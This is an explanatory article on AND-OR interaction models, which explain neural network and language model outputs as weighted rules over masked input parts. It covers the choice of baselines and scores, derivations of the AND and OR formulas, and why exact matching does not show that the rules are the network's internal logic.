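# AND-OR logical models as rule-based explanations of neural network and language model outputs

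## What an AND-OR logical model is

An AND-OR logical model explains one output of a neural network on one input as a sum of weighted rules. Each rule covers a set of input parts, such as words in a sentence or patches in an image. An AND rule adds its weight to the sum when every part in its set is present, and an OR rule adds its weight when at least one part is. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed most of the method for image, text and tabular classifiers, and now applies it to large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another.

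A network that grades film reviews turns a sentence into a score through millions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic which words were responsible. Giving each word a number for its importance is a common remedy, but it works badly when words matter jointly. In "sit down and take it easy", the sense of "calm down" comes from the whole phrase "take it easy", so any importance given to "it" alone is a little misleading. A more useful explanation would briefly list the combinations of words that produced the score, with a number for each.

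### Masked states and triggers

To find the combinations, a researcher masks parts of the input and records how the score changes. The input variables are the n parts of the input that the researcher masks as units. Masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence, such as a padding token. A masked state is a version of the input with a particular selection of its variables masked. Since each variable is either masked or not, n variables give 2^n masked states, including the untouched input and the one with everything masked. If each word is a variable, six words give 64 masked states and twenty give more than a million.

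Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (deep neural networks), introduce the two kinds of rule with two example sentences. The first is "sit down and take it easy", in which the set {take, it, easy} forms an AND interaction, the literature's name for an AND rule. The interaction is active only when all three words are present, so masking any one of them removes its whole effect. This six-word sentence has 64 masked states, and eight of them keep all three words.

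Their second example sentence is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", and the set {boring, disappointing} forms an OR interaction. Either word is enough to push the score towards a negative review, and the effect disappears only when both are masked. The interaction is therefore active in 192 of the sentence's 256 masked states. The effect counts once whether one or both words are present, which makes an OR interaction a natural way to record redundancy.

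Rules extracted from real language models look less tidy than these teaching examples. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report an AND interaction {virtually, virginia} that adds 0.19 to a model's score for the next token "min", and an OR interaction {fly, airspace} that subtracts 0.53 from the score for "rules". A rule of this kind contains only a set of words and a number, so the meaning "calm down" for {take, it, easy} is a reader's interpretation.

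### The model as a sum

The thing to explain has to be a single number, the output score v. For a classifier this is usually the log odds of a class, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the class. For a language model it is usually the log odds of one particular next token. The AND-OR logical model h then assigns a number to every masked state x′ of the input:

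$$h(x') = b + \sum_{S} I^{\text{and}}_{S}\,\text{AND}_{S}(x') + \sum_{S} I^{\text{or}}_{S}\,\text{OR}_{S}(x')$$

Each S is a set of input variables. The first sum runs over the model's AND interactions and the second over its OR interactions. The trigger functions AND and OR equal 1 if x′ triggers the interaction on S and 0 otherwise. I is the interaction effect, the rule's weight, and it can be positive or negative. The constant b is the output when every variable is masked and no rule applies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, write the model in this form. In their example, from a prompt about electromagnetic induction, the interaction {create, magnetic, around} adds 1.88 to a language model's score for the next token "conductors". On a log-odds scale, that multiplies the odds of "conductors" by about six and a half.

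An example with invented numbers shows how the effects add up. In the film review, only "boring" and "disappointing" are input variables, and the other words stay in place. The score is the log odds that the review is positive. The constant is 0.4, the OR interaction between the two words has an effect of −2.0, and their AND interaction has an effect of −0.5, because a reviewer who uses both words is especially unhappy.

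| "boring" | "disappointing" | Triggered | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | none | 0.4 | 60% |
| present | masked | OR | −1.6 | 17% |
| masked | present | OR | −1.6 | 17% |
| present | present | OR and AND | −2.1 | 11% |

The order of an interaction is the number of input variables it contains. {boring, disappointing} has order 2 and {take, it, easy} has order 3. A single word can also have an effect, as an interaction of order 1. AND and OR are then equivalent, since both require only that the word be present. Researchers in this area use order to measure how complicated a rule is. Li and colleagues, for example, count orders 1 to 3 as low and orders 4 and above as high.

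As the table shows, the output is a number. The model is logical only in its triggers, each of which is a yes-or-no condition on which words are present. It then adds up the effects of the rules that apply. It never concludes that a sentence is true or false, and no rule uses another rule's result the way a step in a proof uses earlier steps. A class can lose even when a rule with a large positive effect applies, if enough negative effects apply too.

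### A stand-in for one input

The AND-OR model is a surrogate, meaning a simpler function that stands in for the network for the purpose of explanation. It is also local, since it covers only the masked states of one input and has to be rebuilt for the next. LIME and SHAP are older, well-known tools of this type. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as simple models that researchers fit to predict a complicated model's behaviour in a small region around a given input. The AND-OR model adds weights for whole sets of variables.

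Locality means that a rule found in one sentence may not hold in others. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with images in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. The pixels showing a cat's head in one photograph may form an interaction with a large effect, while the pixels at the same positions in a photograph of a bus probably have an effect near zero.

For language models, the explanation also depends on the text around the question. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave a model a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, then changed only the word "Answers" in the prompt template to "ANSWERS". The effect of {lay, eggs} barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the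 right answer to a wrong one. The explanation therefore applies to one input in one setting, and researchers have to measure whether some rules recur more widely.

### Two things called faithfulness

Papers on AND-OR models regularly describe them as faithful, and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Li and Zhang define faithfulness as agreement of outputs. A set of interactions is faithful if, for each of the 2^n masked states, the effects of the triggered interactions add up to the network's score on that state. The papers call this exact matching the universal matching property. The condition is demanding in one respect, because an explanation that meets it correctly predicts the network's score when any selection of words is masked, which per-word importance scores generally cannot do.

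Many other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the model's internal computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. The paper notes that nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The choice of proxy matters because criteria for faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats formally. One proxy, used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is similar to matching outputs on masked sentences, but the related inputs are nearby counterfactual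 questions rather than the same sentence with parts masked.

Matching a network's outputs does not show that an AND-OR model matches its internal computation, because the interaction effects are calculated only from the network's scores on the masked states. Suppose one network has a unit deep inside that responds to the phrase "take it easy", and another has simply memorised a table of 64 scores. If their scores are equal, the procedure will produce the same rules for both. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues similarly that two scientific models can compute the same input-output map, one through the structure of the phenomenon they describe and the other through a quite different structure. The argument also applies, with little adjustment, to an explanation and a network.

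When both AND and OR interactions are allowed, more than one list of rules can fit the same outputs. The four scores in the table above are also matched exactly by a list with no OR interaction: a constant of 0.4, an effect of −2.0 for "boring", another −2.0 for "disappointing", and +1.5 for the two together. The combination of the two words has a positive effect in this list because it offsets some double counting, whereas in the earlier list it makes the review look worse than either word does. Someone who wants to know what the network really does with the pair therefore gets two different answers, and has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, such as which list is shorter.

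Researchers differ on whether matching a model's outputs shows that the rules are its internal logic. Qin and colleagues move from exact matching to the view that interactions "constitute the LLM's internal logic", which matching alone can't support. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, are more cautious in places. They contrast their approach with work that looks for the roles of individual neurons or circuits (small groups of connected components), and hold that the whole network encodes the interactions. They also concede that AND-OR interactions are one possible representation, a projection of whatever patterns the network has, and "not fully equivalent to the true function". They treat the rules as more than a convenient summary because of further findings that a small number of rules usually suffices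 and that many of the same rules appear across different inputs and models.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics of AND-OR logical models comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players share what they earn together. A cooperative game assigns a worth to every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. The economist John Harsanyi gave each coalition a "dividend", the part of its worth left after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Papers on neural networks usually cite Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, although *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) dates the concept to 1959.

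Dehez also links the dividends to earlier work by Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 that every game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which is worth 1 if all the members of a particular coalition take part and 0 otherwise. The dividends are the weights. If we replace players with words, absent players with masked words and worth with the network's score, Shapley's simple games become AND triggers and the dividends become their effects. Harsanyi further showed that splitting each dividend equally among the coalition's members gives the Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP's per-word importance scores. An effect of 3 for {take, it, easy} thus becomes one point for each word, which no longer shows that the effect required all three words together.

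In 2021, Ren and colleagues applied the dividend to neural networks, using only AND interactions. They tested it on sentiment and grammar classifiers, image classifiers and models of tabular data, and published the work in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The paper arranges the rules in an "And-Or graph", a term that can mislead readers who know the later papers. The "Or" is a top node that adds up the AND effects, and the paper has no OR interactions in the sense used here.

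Li and Zhang added OR interactions in 2023, in a technical note that summarises methods from a study of a Go-playing network. They wanted to make explanations shorter. AND interactions can express any OR interaction, but an OR over two words takes three AND interactions, and an OR over five words takes 31.

In the same year, *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) became the first paper to apply the method to a language model. It applied AND interactions to OPT-1.3b, which has 1.3 billion parameters, as the model completed sentences about physics, medicine and other factual subjects. Later papers used both AND and OR rules. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) studied legal judgments by language models, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness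 of SFT in LLMs* (2026) studied the effects of fine-tuning. By 2026, researchers outside Shanghai Jiao Tong were also using the method. Qin and colleagues at Tongji University ran it on 50 open-source language models.

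## Choosing the input parts, the masked state and the score

Before computing any rules, a researcher must choose which parts of the input to mask, what to replace them with, and which number to read from the network. Different choices can produce different rules for the same network and sentence, and each set of rules can still match the network exactly.

### Which parts to mask

Each extra input variable doubles the number of times the network has to run, so researchers keep n small, usually around ten. Most prompts are longer than that, so Zhang and colleagues picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand from each of their prompts to language models. When a phrase was several tokens long, they masked all of its tokens together. They never masked the remaining words.

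For image classifiers, the method masks the network's early features instead of pixels. It divides the grid of feature values from an early layer into 25 blocks, five by five. The ten blocks with the highest average activation become the input variables, and the other fifteen are never masked. The rules therefore cannot include those fifteen blocks or anything the first layers did to the picture before the masking. For 3D point clouds of motorbikes, the input variables are nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. The method masks a part by moving its points to the centre of the object.

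Other papers select words differently. Lou and colleagues also use ten words, but drop articles, prepositions and conjunctions from longer prompts before choosing. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, a legal study, condenses each case and then uses ten informative phrases chosen by hand, such as "with an axe". It also makes sure that removing all ten substantially changes the judgment. This is a sensible precaution, since otherwise the unmasked text might determine the judgment.

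Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, studied small models that learn to imitate larger ones. They used 13 words from the instruction in each prompt as input variables, choosing whole words because models split text into tokens differently. For example, GPT-2 splits "Elements" in two, while LLaMA keeps it whole. One prompt in their dataset asks for the old name of the Go Between Bridge in Brisbane and supplies a passage that contains the answer, "Hale Street Link". Only words from the question are input variables, so the rules can show how the question affects the answer, but not which words of the passage the model used to find it.

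Some of the influence of unmasked words goes into the constant, and the rest goes into the rules for the words that the researcher selected. Ren and colleagues prove that if a variable is always present, the AND effect of any set S becomes its old effect plus the old effect of S with that variable added. Suppose {take, it, easy} has an effect of 3 and {take, it} has none. If "easy" is never masked, the explanation will contain a rule {take, it} with an effect of 3, and readers won't be able to tell from the explanation that the rule needs "easy".

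The film review from the previous section shows how much the choice of input variables can change an explanation. With both "boring" and "disappointing" as input variables, the biggest rule was an OR interaction of −2.0. If the researcher keeps "disappointing" in the text and masks only "boring", the score is −1.6 without "boring" and −2.1 with it. The explanation then has no OR interaction, only a constant of −1.6 and a rule for "boring" with an effect of −0.5, so the word seems to matter little.

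This also affects any claim about the order of the rules. A rule that has order 2 among ten selected words might have order 5 if every word in the sentence could be masked, so a finding that most rules are short depends partly on the selection. A researcher can cover the whole input by using coarser parts. In another test on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring blocks into 13 variables that together cover the full grid, but no rule can then distinguish between two blocks merged into the same variable.

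### What to put in place of a masked part

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so masking part of an image means replacing its values with substitutes, called baseline values. Simple choices are zero and the variable's average over many inputs. Some researchers blur the masked part of an image instead. For language models, Zhang and colleagues, like Lou and colleagues, replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, with a fixed embedding meant to carry no information. Wang and colleagues replace the word with a dedicated mask token.

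None of these is obviously the same as absence. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that black or grey patches add new shapes to a picture. For example, blacking out a bird's forehead, eyes and beak may create a black line that the network responds to. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse outline, so some of the original effect remains.

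Ren and colleagues choose the baseline by optimisation. They start each baseline at the variable's mean (or at black, for pictures of handwritten digits) and adjust it to minimise the sum of the absolute effects, which tends to leave fewer large effects. The squared distance from the starting point can't exceed 1% of the variable's variance, so the baseline can move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On a small network that detects commercials in television news, the adjusted baselines gave fewer strong rules than the means did.

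The small range matters because, without a limit like this, an optimiser could set every baseline to the variable's actual value, and masking would change nothing. All the masked states would then have the same score, every effect would be zero, and the constant would equal the whole output. The explanation would match the network exactly but contain no rules.

A perfect match is no evidence that the baseline represents absence, because the researcher calculates the effects from whatever scores the baseline produces. There are 2^n masked states and, with AND rules alone, 2^n adjustable numbers including the constant, so a perfect fit always exists. Ren and colleagues treat this as an advantage because changing the baselines "always ensures" zero error and affects only the size of the effects. Researchers can therefore search for baselines without losing the exact fit.

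Ren, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that takes two numbers, p and q, and outputs (p − 2)(q − 3). For the input p = 3 and q = 4, the score is 1. The natural baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one makes the product zero. A researcher who doesn't know this might use 1 for both.

| p | q | Score with baselines 2 and 3 | Score with baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
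| masked | masked | 0 | 2 |
| present | masked | 0 | −2 |
| masked | present | 0 | −1 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 |

With the natural baselines, the explanation is one AND rule, {p, q}, with an effect of 1. With the other pair of baselines, it has a constant of 2 and effects of −4 for p, −3 for q and +6 for the two together. Each explanation matches all four scores computed with its own baselines. The importance of each input also changes. Splitting the joint effect equally between p and q gives them 0.5 each with the natural baselines, but −1 and 0 with the other pair.

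More generally, Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a product like this forms one rule and a researcher gets m of its baselines wrong, the explanation can contain up to 2^m rules. A five-variable rule with three wrong baselines can turn into eight rules, seven of which have a lower order than the original. They conclude that the best baselines give the fewest strong rules. This works well when the function consists of a few rules, but it is harder to justify for a trained network, because one thing researchers want to find out is whether a few rules suffice. If they choose baselines for sparsity, as in the legal study, the resulting rules are sparse partly because of that choice.

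### Are masked inputs too strange?

A more basic worry is that a network trained on whole sentences and photographs may behave oddly when half the input is missing. Its scores on masked states would then reflect how it handles damaged inputs rather than intact ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) discusses this problem for explanations of text models and argues for altered inputs that still resemble the training data.

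Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. The errors lean consistently towards one class, and the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. They also test a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on medical questions with some words replaced by a placeholder.

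Sridhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, but the problem carries over to AND-OR models. Suppose that each masked patch lowers the log odds of "tumour" by 0.3, whatever the patch contains. A fully masked image of ten patches then scores 3 points too low, and restoring any patch recovers 0.3 of that. The explanation would give all ten patches a spurious effect of +0.3 in favour of "tumour", including patches of empty background. If the bias didn't grow by the same amount with each masked patch, it would also produce spurious higher-order rules.

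Short AND rules are computed from the most heavily masked inputs, although researchers tend to regard them as the most reliable. In an explanation made only of AND rules, the effect of a two-word rule depends on four scores: with both words present, with each one alone, and with neither. All the other input variables are masked in each case, so with ten input variables, at least eight are masked every time.

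Wang and colleagues say their mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". This seems doubtful, because the models they studied (GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA) learned to continue ordinary text, not sentences with several blanks in them.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues reply more convincingly that an input that looks strange to a person isn't necessarily strange to a network, since different networks respond to different things. Masking should remove the rules that involve the masked variable without creating new ones, and a researcher can measure whether it does. Their measure takes the total strength of the rules in a partly masked image, subtracts the total for white noise, and divides by the total for the original image. A lower score is better. They tried it on 20 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour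 photographs).

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible content, given the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean is the second-best choice for digits and the worst for photographs, so a researcher can't rely on one fixed baseline everywhere. Filling the gap with plausible content comes closest to keeping the input familiar, but it does only moderately well. In language, it can also put back the word that the researcher meant to remove, since the most plausible way to fill the gap in "take it ..." may be "easy".

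The good result for learned baselines is less impressive than it looks, because the optimiser chose them to reduce the strength of the rules, and weaker rules score better on the measure. Two other findings are less affected by this overlap. White noise is very unlike normal images but triggered far fewer strong rules, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce many strong rules. On 100 artificial functions with known baselines of 0 or 1, the method's estimate was closer to the correct value than to the other about 98% of the time, though those functions were designed to have few rules. The reply shows that strange-looking inputs aren't automatically useless, but it leaves open how much a language model's behaviour on a mostly masked prompt depends on the original prompt.

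Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a simple correction to the network's outputs, without retraining the network. They fit the correction so that predictions on masked inputs agree with the prediction on the intact input. This suits a method that ranks features, but it's less clear that it would suit AND-OR models, whose effects consist of the changes in output that masking causes.

### Which number to explain

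Most of these papers use log odds as the score to explain, and the choice of score alone can create or remove interactions. For example, a model's log odds for a class might be −4 when two words are masked, and unmasking each word might add 2.

| Words present | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| first only | −2 | 0.119 |
| second only | −2 | 0.119 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 |

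In log odds, each word has an effect of 2 and there is no interaction. When the same model outputs are expressed as probabilities, each word alone adds about 0.10, so without an interaction the two together should reach about 0.22, but they reach 0.50. The AND effect of the pair is therefore 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28, which is larger than the effect of either word.

The interaction comes from the curve that turns log odds into probabilities, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. If the log odds started at 0 instead of −4, the probabilities would be 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the AND effect would be −0.28. An explanation that allows OR rules could describe the same numbers as redundancy between the words. So on the probability scale, two words can seem to reinforce each other or to be redundant, depending on the starting probability.

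Log odds avoid this, and another good reason to prefer them is that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Wang and colleagues instead argue that exact matching requires a score without upper or lower limits, but their own proof doesn't depend on this. The proof uses only algebra and works for any numbers, including the four probabilities in the table. A constant of 0.018, two effects of 0.101 and an interaction of 0.28 reproduce those probabilities exactly, apart from rounding.

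Log odds can give large weight to changes between very small probabilities. A rise in a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds 2.3 to the log odds, as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. When most of a prompt is masked, the correct next token may well be very improbable, so some large effects could reflect changes in the probability of a token that the model would almost never produce.

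When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one score. The legal study and the fine-tuning study, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, add up the tokens' log odds. Wang and colleagues instead take the log odds of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers don't get larger scores just because they are long. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0, the same as for two tokens at 0.5 each. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, which has log odds of −0.85. Both methods score each token with the earlier tokens of the correct answer unmasked in the input. A word in the prompt may therefore appear to have little effect on the end of an answer because the beginning already makes the end predictable.

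## Computing the effect of each rule

After choosing the input variables, the baseline values and the score, a researcher runs the network once on each masked state to get its score. Ten input variables require 1,024 runs. The researcher then uses arithmetic to calculate each rule's effect from these scores, without running the network again.

In the formulas below, v(T) is the score when the variables in the set T are present and the others are masked. N is the set of all input variables, so v(N) is the score for the intact input, and v(∅) is the score with every variable masked.

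### The AND formula

The constant is v(∅), since no rule applies when everything is masked. If only "take" is present, the only rule that applies is the one for "take", so its effect must be v({take}) − v(∅). If "take" and "easy" are both present, the pair's effect is whatever remains of the score after subtracting the constant and the two single-word effects:

$$I^{\text{and}}_{\{\text{take, easy}\}} = v(\{\text{take, easy}\}) - v(\{\text{take}\}) - v(\{\text{easy}\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

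The last term has a plus sign because both single-word scores include the constant. Subtracting both scores removes the constant twice, so it has to be added back once.

Larger sets work the same way. Here are invented scores for three words, with the effect of the AND rule on each set:

| Words present | Score | Effect of the rule on exactly these words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 (the constant) |
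| take | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| it | 1 | 0 |
| easy | 2 | 1 |
| take, it | 1.5 | 0 |
| take, easy | 3 | 0.5 |
| it, easy | 2 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 6 | 3 |

The effect for all three words is the full score, minus the three two-word scores, plus the three one-word scores, minus the score with nothing present: 6 − 6.5 + 4.5 − 1 = 3. The alternating signs cancel the contributions of every smaller rule. The rule for "take" contributes to the full score, two of the two-word scores and one of the one-word scores, so it counts 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 times. The rule for {take, easy} counts 1 − 1 = 0 times, and the constant counts 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0 times. Only the rule for all three words remains, because it contributes only to the full score. This method is called inclusion-exclusion, and it is also used to count people in overlapping groups.

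For any set S, the formula is

$$I^{\text{and}}_{S} = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

where |S| is the number of variables in S. This is the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, and Lou and colleagues also call it by its name in combinatorics, the Möbius transform. Readers who look it up in Li and Zhang will find a misprint, v(S) instead of v(L) inside the sum. Taken literally, the misprint would make every effect except the constant zero.

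An effect is also a difference between differences. Unmasking "easy" adds 1 to the score when "take" is masked and 1.5 when "take" is present, so the pair's effect is the difference, 0.5. When "it" is unmasked, the pair's effect rises from 0.5 to 3.5, so the effect for all three words is 3. A computer can find all the effects quickly by taking differences for one variable after another, which takes 5,120 subtractions for ten variables.

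*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) relates the same quantity to the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function around the baseline values as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of some variables' distances from their baselines. In a face recogniser, one term might multiply the square of the eye variable's distance by the distances for the nose and mouth. This term becomes zero when any of the three variables returns to its baseline, so it behaves like an AND rule. The AND effect of {eye, nose, mouth} is the sum of all the terms that contain exactly those three variables, so one number in the explanation can combine many terms. Many networks use units with a sharp bend and have no such expansion, so Deng and colleagues analyse a smooth approximation of them, although the alternating sum itself doesn't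 require smoothness.

### Why the effects add up to the score

Exact matching means that in every masked state T, the constant and the effects of the triggered rules add up to v(T). An AND rule applies when all its variables are present, so the triggered rules are those whose sets lie inside T. If the empty set stands for the constant, the claim is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq T} I^{\text{and}}_{S} = v(T) \quad \text{for every } T \subseteq N$$

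Ren and colleagues prove it by rearranging a sum. They start by replacing each effect with its formula:

$$\sum_{S \subseteq T} I^{\text{and}}_{S} = \sum_{S \subseteq T}\; \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

Each score v(L) now appears many times, once for every set S that contains L and lies inside T. Collecting these appearances gives

$$\sum_{L \subseteq T} v(L) \left[\, \sum_{L \subseteq S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} \right]$$

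The remaining step is to work out the bracket. Suppose that T has d variables that are not in L. Each S in the bracket consists of L and some selection of those d variables. There are "d choose m" ways to select m of them, and each selection has the sign (−1)^m. By the binomial theorem,

$$\sum_{m=0}^{d} \binom{d}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^d$$

This is 0 whenever d is at least 1, so every score except v(T) cancels. When L is T, d is 0 and the bracket contains a single +1, so the sum is v(T), which completes the proof.

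With the scores in the table, the state in which "take" and "easy" are present triggers the constant and three rules with non-zero effects. Together they add up to 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3, which is the score for that state. The sum matches the score because each rule's effect is defined as the part of the score that the smaller rules leave unexplained.

### The OR formula

The OR formula starts from the intact input and removes words:

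$$I^{\text{or}}_{S} = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

Here N∖L means that the variables in L are masked and all the others are present. For a single word, the formula gives the drop in score from v(N) when that word is masked. For two words, it gives the drop from masking both, minus the drops from masking each one alone. If the words are redundant, masking either one lowers the score only a little because the other is still present, but masking both lowers it a lot, so the OR effect is large.

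The formula follows from the AND formula if we exchange "present" and "masked". Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, and Qin and colleagues both describe this exchange. The baseline becomes the input, and the real words become the things that mask it. An AND rule in the exchanged version applies when all the words in its set are masked in the ordinary sense. Let J be the effects in this version. The proof above works for any list of scores, so it also works for the relabelled list:

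$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} J_{S}$$

When everything is masked, all the J rules apply and add up to v(∅). Making the words in T present switches off every rule whose set contains at least one of them. Therefore

$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) - \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} J_{S}$$

The sum now covers exactly the sets with at least one word present, which is the condition that triggers an OR rule. Setting each OR effect to −J gives the OR formula and accounts for its minus sign. It also proves that the OR rules match exactly.

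The exchange also means that a two-word OR rule depends on scores with at most two words masked, whereas a two-word AND rule depends on the most heavily masked inputs. In an explanation with only OR rules, strange, heavily masked inputs are therefore a concern mostly for the long rules. This advantage is less clear when an explanation mixes AND and OR rules, because the OR formula then applies to only part of the score.

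### The same scores explained both ways

Suppose that a film review scores 0 when "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked, and −2 when either or both are present.

| Rule | Effect with AND rules only | Effect with OR rules only |
|---|---|---|
| {boring} | −2 − 0 = −2 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |
| {disappointing} | −2 − 0 = −2 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |
| {boring, disappointing} | −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +2 | −(−2 + 2 + 2 + 0) = −2 |

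Both columns reproduce all four scores. The AND rules need three effects, including a +2 that corrects for double counting, and the OR rules need one.

The difference grows quickly with the number of words. Let x be 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is masked. The product of (1 − x) over m words is 1 only when all of them are masked, so the trigger of an OR rule is

$$1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_m)$$

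Multiplying this out for three words gives

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$$

Each product of x's is the trigger of an AND rule. There is one for every non-empty subset of the words, so an OR rule over m words becomes 2^m − 1 AND rules. Their effects have alternating signs but are all the same size, so a researcher can't shorten the list by dropping weak rules. For example, an OR rule over ten words with an effect of −2 becomes 1,023 AND rules, 512 with an effect of −2 and 511 with an effect of +2.

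Conversely, if a score is 3 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, one AND rule is enough, but an explanation with only OR rules needs +3 for each word and −3 for the rule that at least one of them is present. So AND rules aren't inherently simpler than OR rules.

### What exact matching shows

For two words, exact matching requires four equations:

$$\begin{aligned} v(\emptyset) &= b \\ v(\{1\}) &= b + I_1 \\ v(\{2\}) &= b + I_2 \\ v(\{1,2\}) &= b + I_1 + I_2 + I_{12} \end{aligned}$$

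The four unknowns are the constant and the three effects. The first equation gives the constant, and each later equation adds one new unknown, so a solution always exists. With n variables there are 2^n equations in 2^n unknowns, which can be solved the same way, from the smallest sets to the largest.

This argument holds wherever the scores come from. Suppose that four rolls of a die give 3 for the fully masked review, 1 for "boring" alone, 6 for "disappointing" alone and 2 for both. The constant is 3, and the effects are −2 for "boring", +3 for "disappointing" and −2 for the pair. These add up to 2 for the intact review, and the rules reproduce the other three scores as well. The rules only restate four die rolls, but someone who saw nothing else might conclude that "disappointing" improves a review, though by less when "boring" is also present.

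The exact matching theorem holds equally for trained and untrained networks. In the 2024 paper on training dynamics, Qihan Ren and colleagues computed rules for networks with random parameters before training. Most of the total strength was in rules of medium order, and the first phase of training removed much of that strength. The high total at medium order may partly reflect the number of rules, because they added up the strengths of all the rules of each order, and ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

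Since the formulas need only one number for each masked state, researchers can also apply them inside a network. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier on the features of an inner layer, use its log odds as the score, and compare the resulting rules across layers. The theorem's generality is useful here, but it also means that the theorem reveals nothing special about the network.

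Some papers draw a much stronger conclusion. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) calls exact matching "a powerful theorem" guaranteeing that the rules can roughly count as the network's primitive inference patterns. In the paper on training dynamics, Qihan Ren and colleagues argue that if an AND effect is non-zero, the network as a whole must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship, even if no single neuron does.

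This is true if "encode" means only that the scores can be written in this way. A non-zero effect for a pair shows that the score isn't a constant plus a separate contribution from each word. But in this sense, the review network above encodes both an AND relationship with an effect of +2 and an OR relationship with an effect of −2. Either description fits the scores, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the network computes either of them. The same paper makes a similar point about older surrogate models, whose good match with a network's output "cannot fully guarantee that the two models use exactly the same inference patterns". A perfect match doesn't solve this problem, because one exists for every possible list of scores.

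Jie Ren and colleagues argue that exact matching sets their method apart, because earlier explanations can't reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs. This difference matters in practice, but it comes largely from the number of adjustable values. To fit the 1,024 scores for a ten-word input, an explanation with one weight per word has 11 numbers, including a constant, while an AND-only explanation has 1,024.

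The theorem guarantees that the full list of effects is enough to recover every score, so errors arise only when a researcher drops some rules or deliberately allows a small mismatch.

Evidence that a network reasons by rules must come from other findings, such as the sparsity and recurrence that Zhang and colleagues rely on. Those findings were not guaranteed. A list of 1,024 random scores would normally need nearly all of its 1,024 effects to reproduce it, and a rule computed from one random list would reappear in another only by chance.

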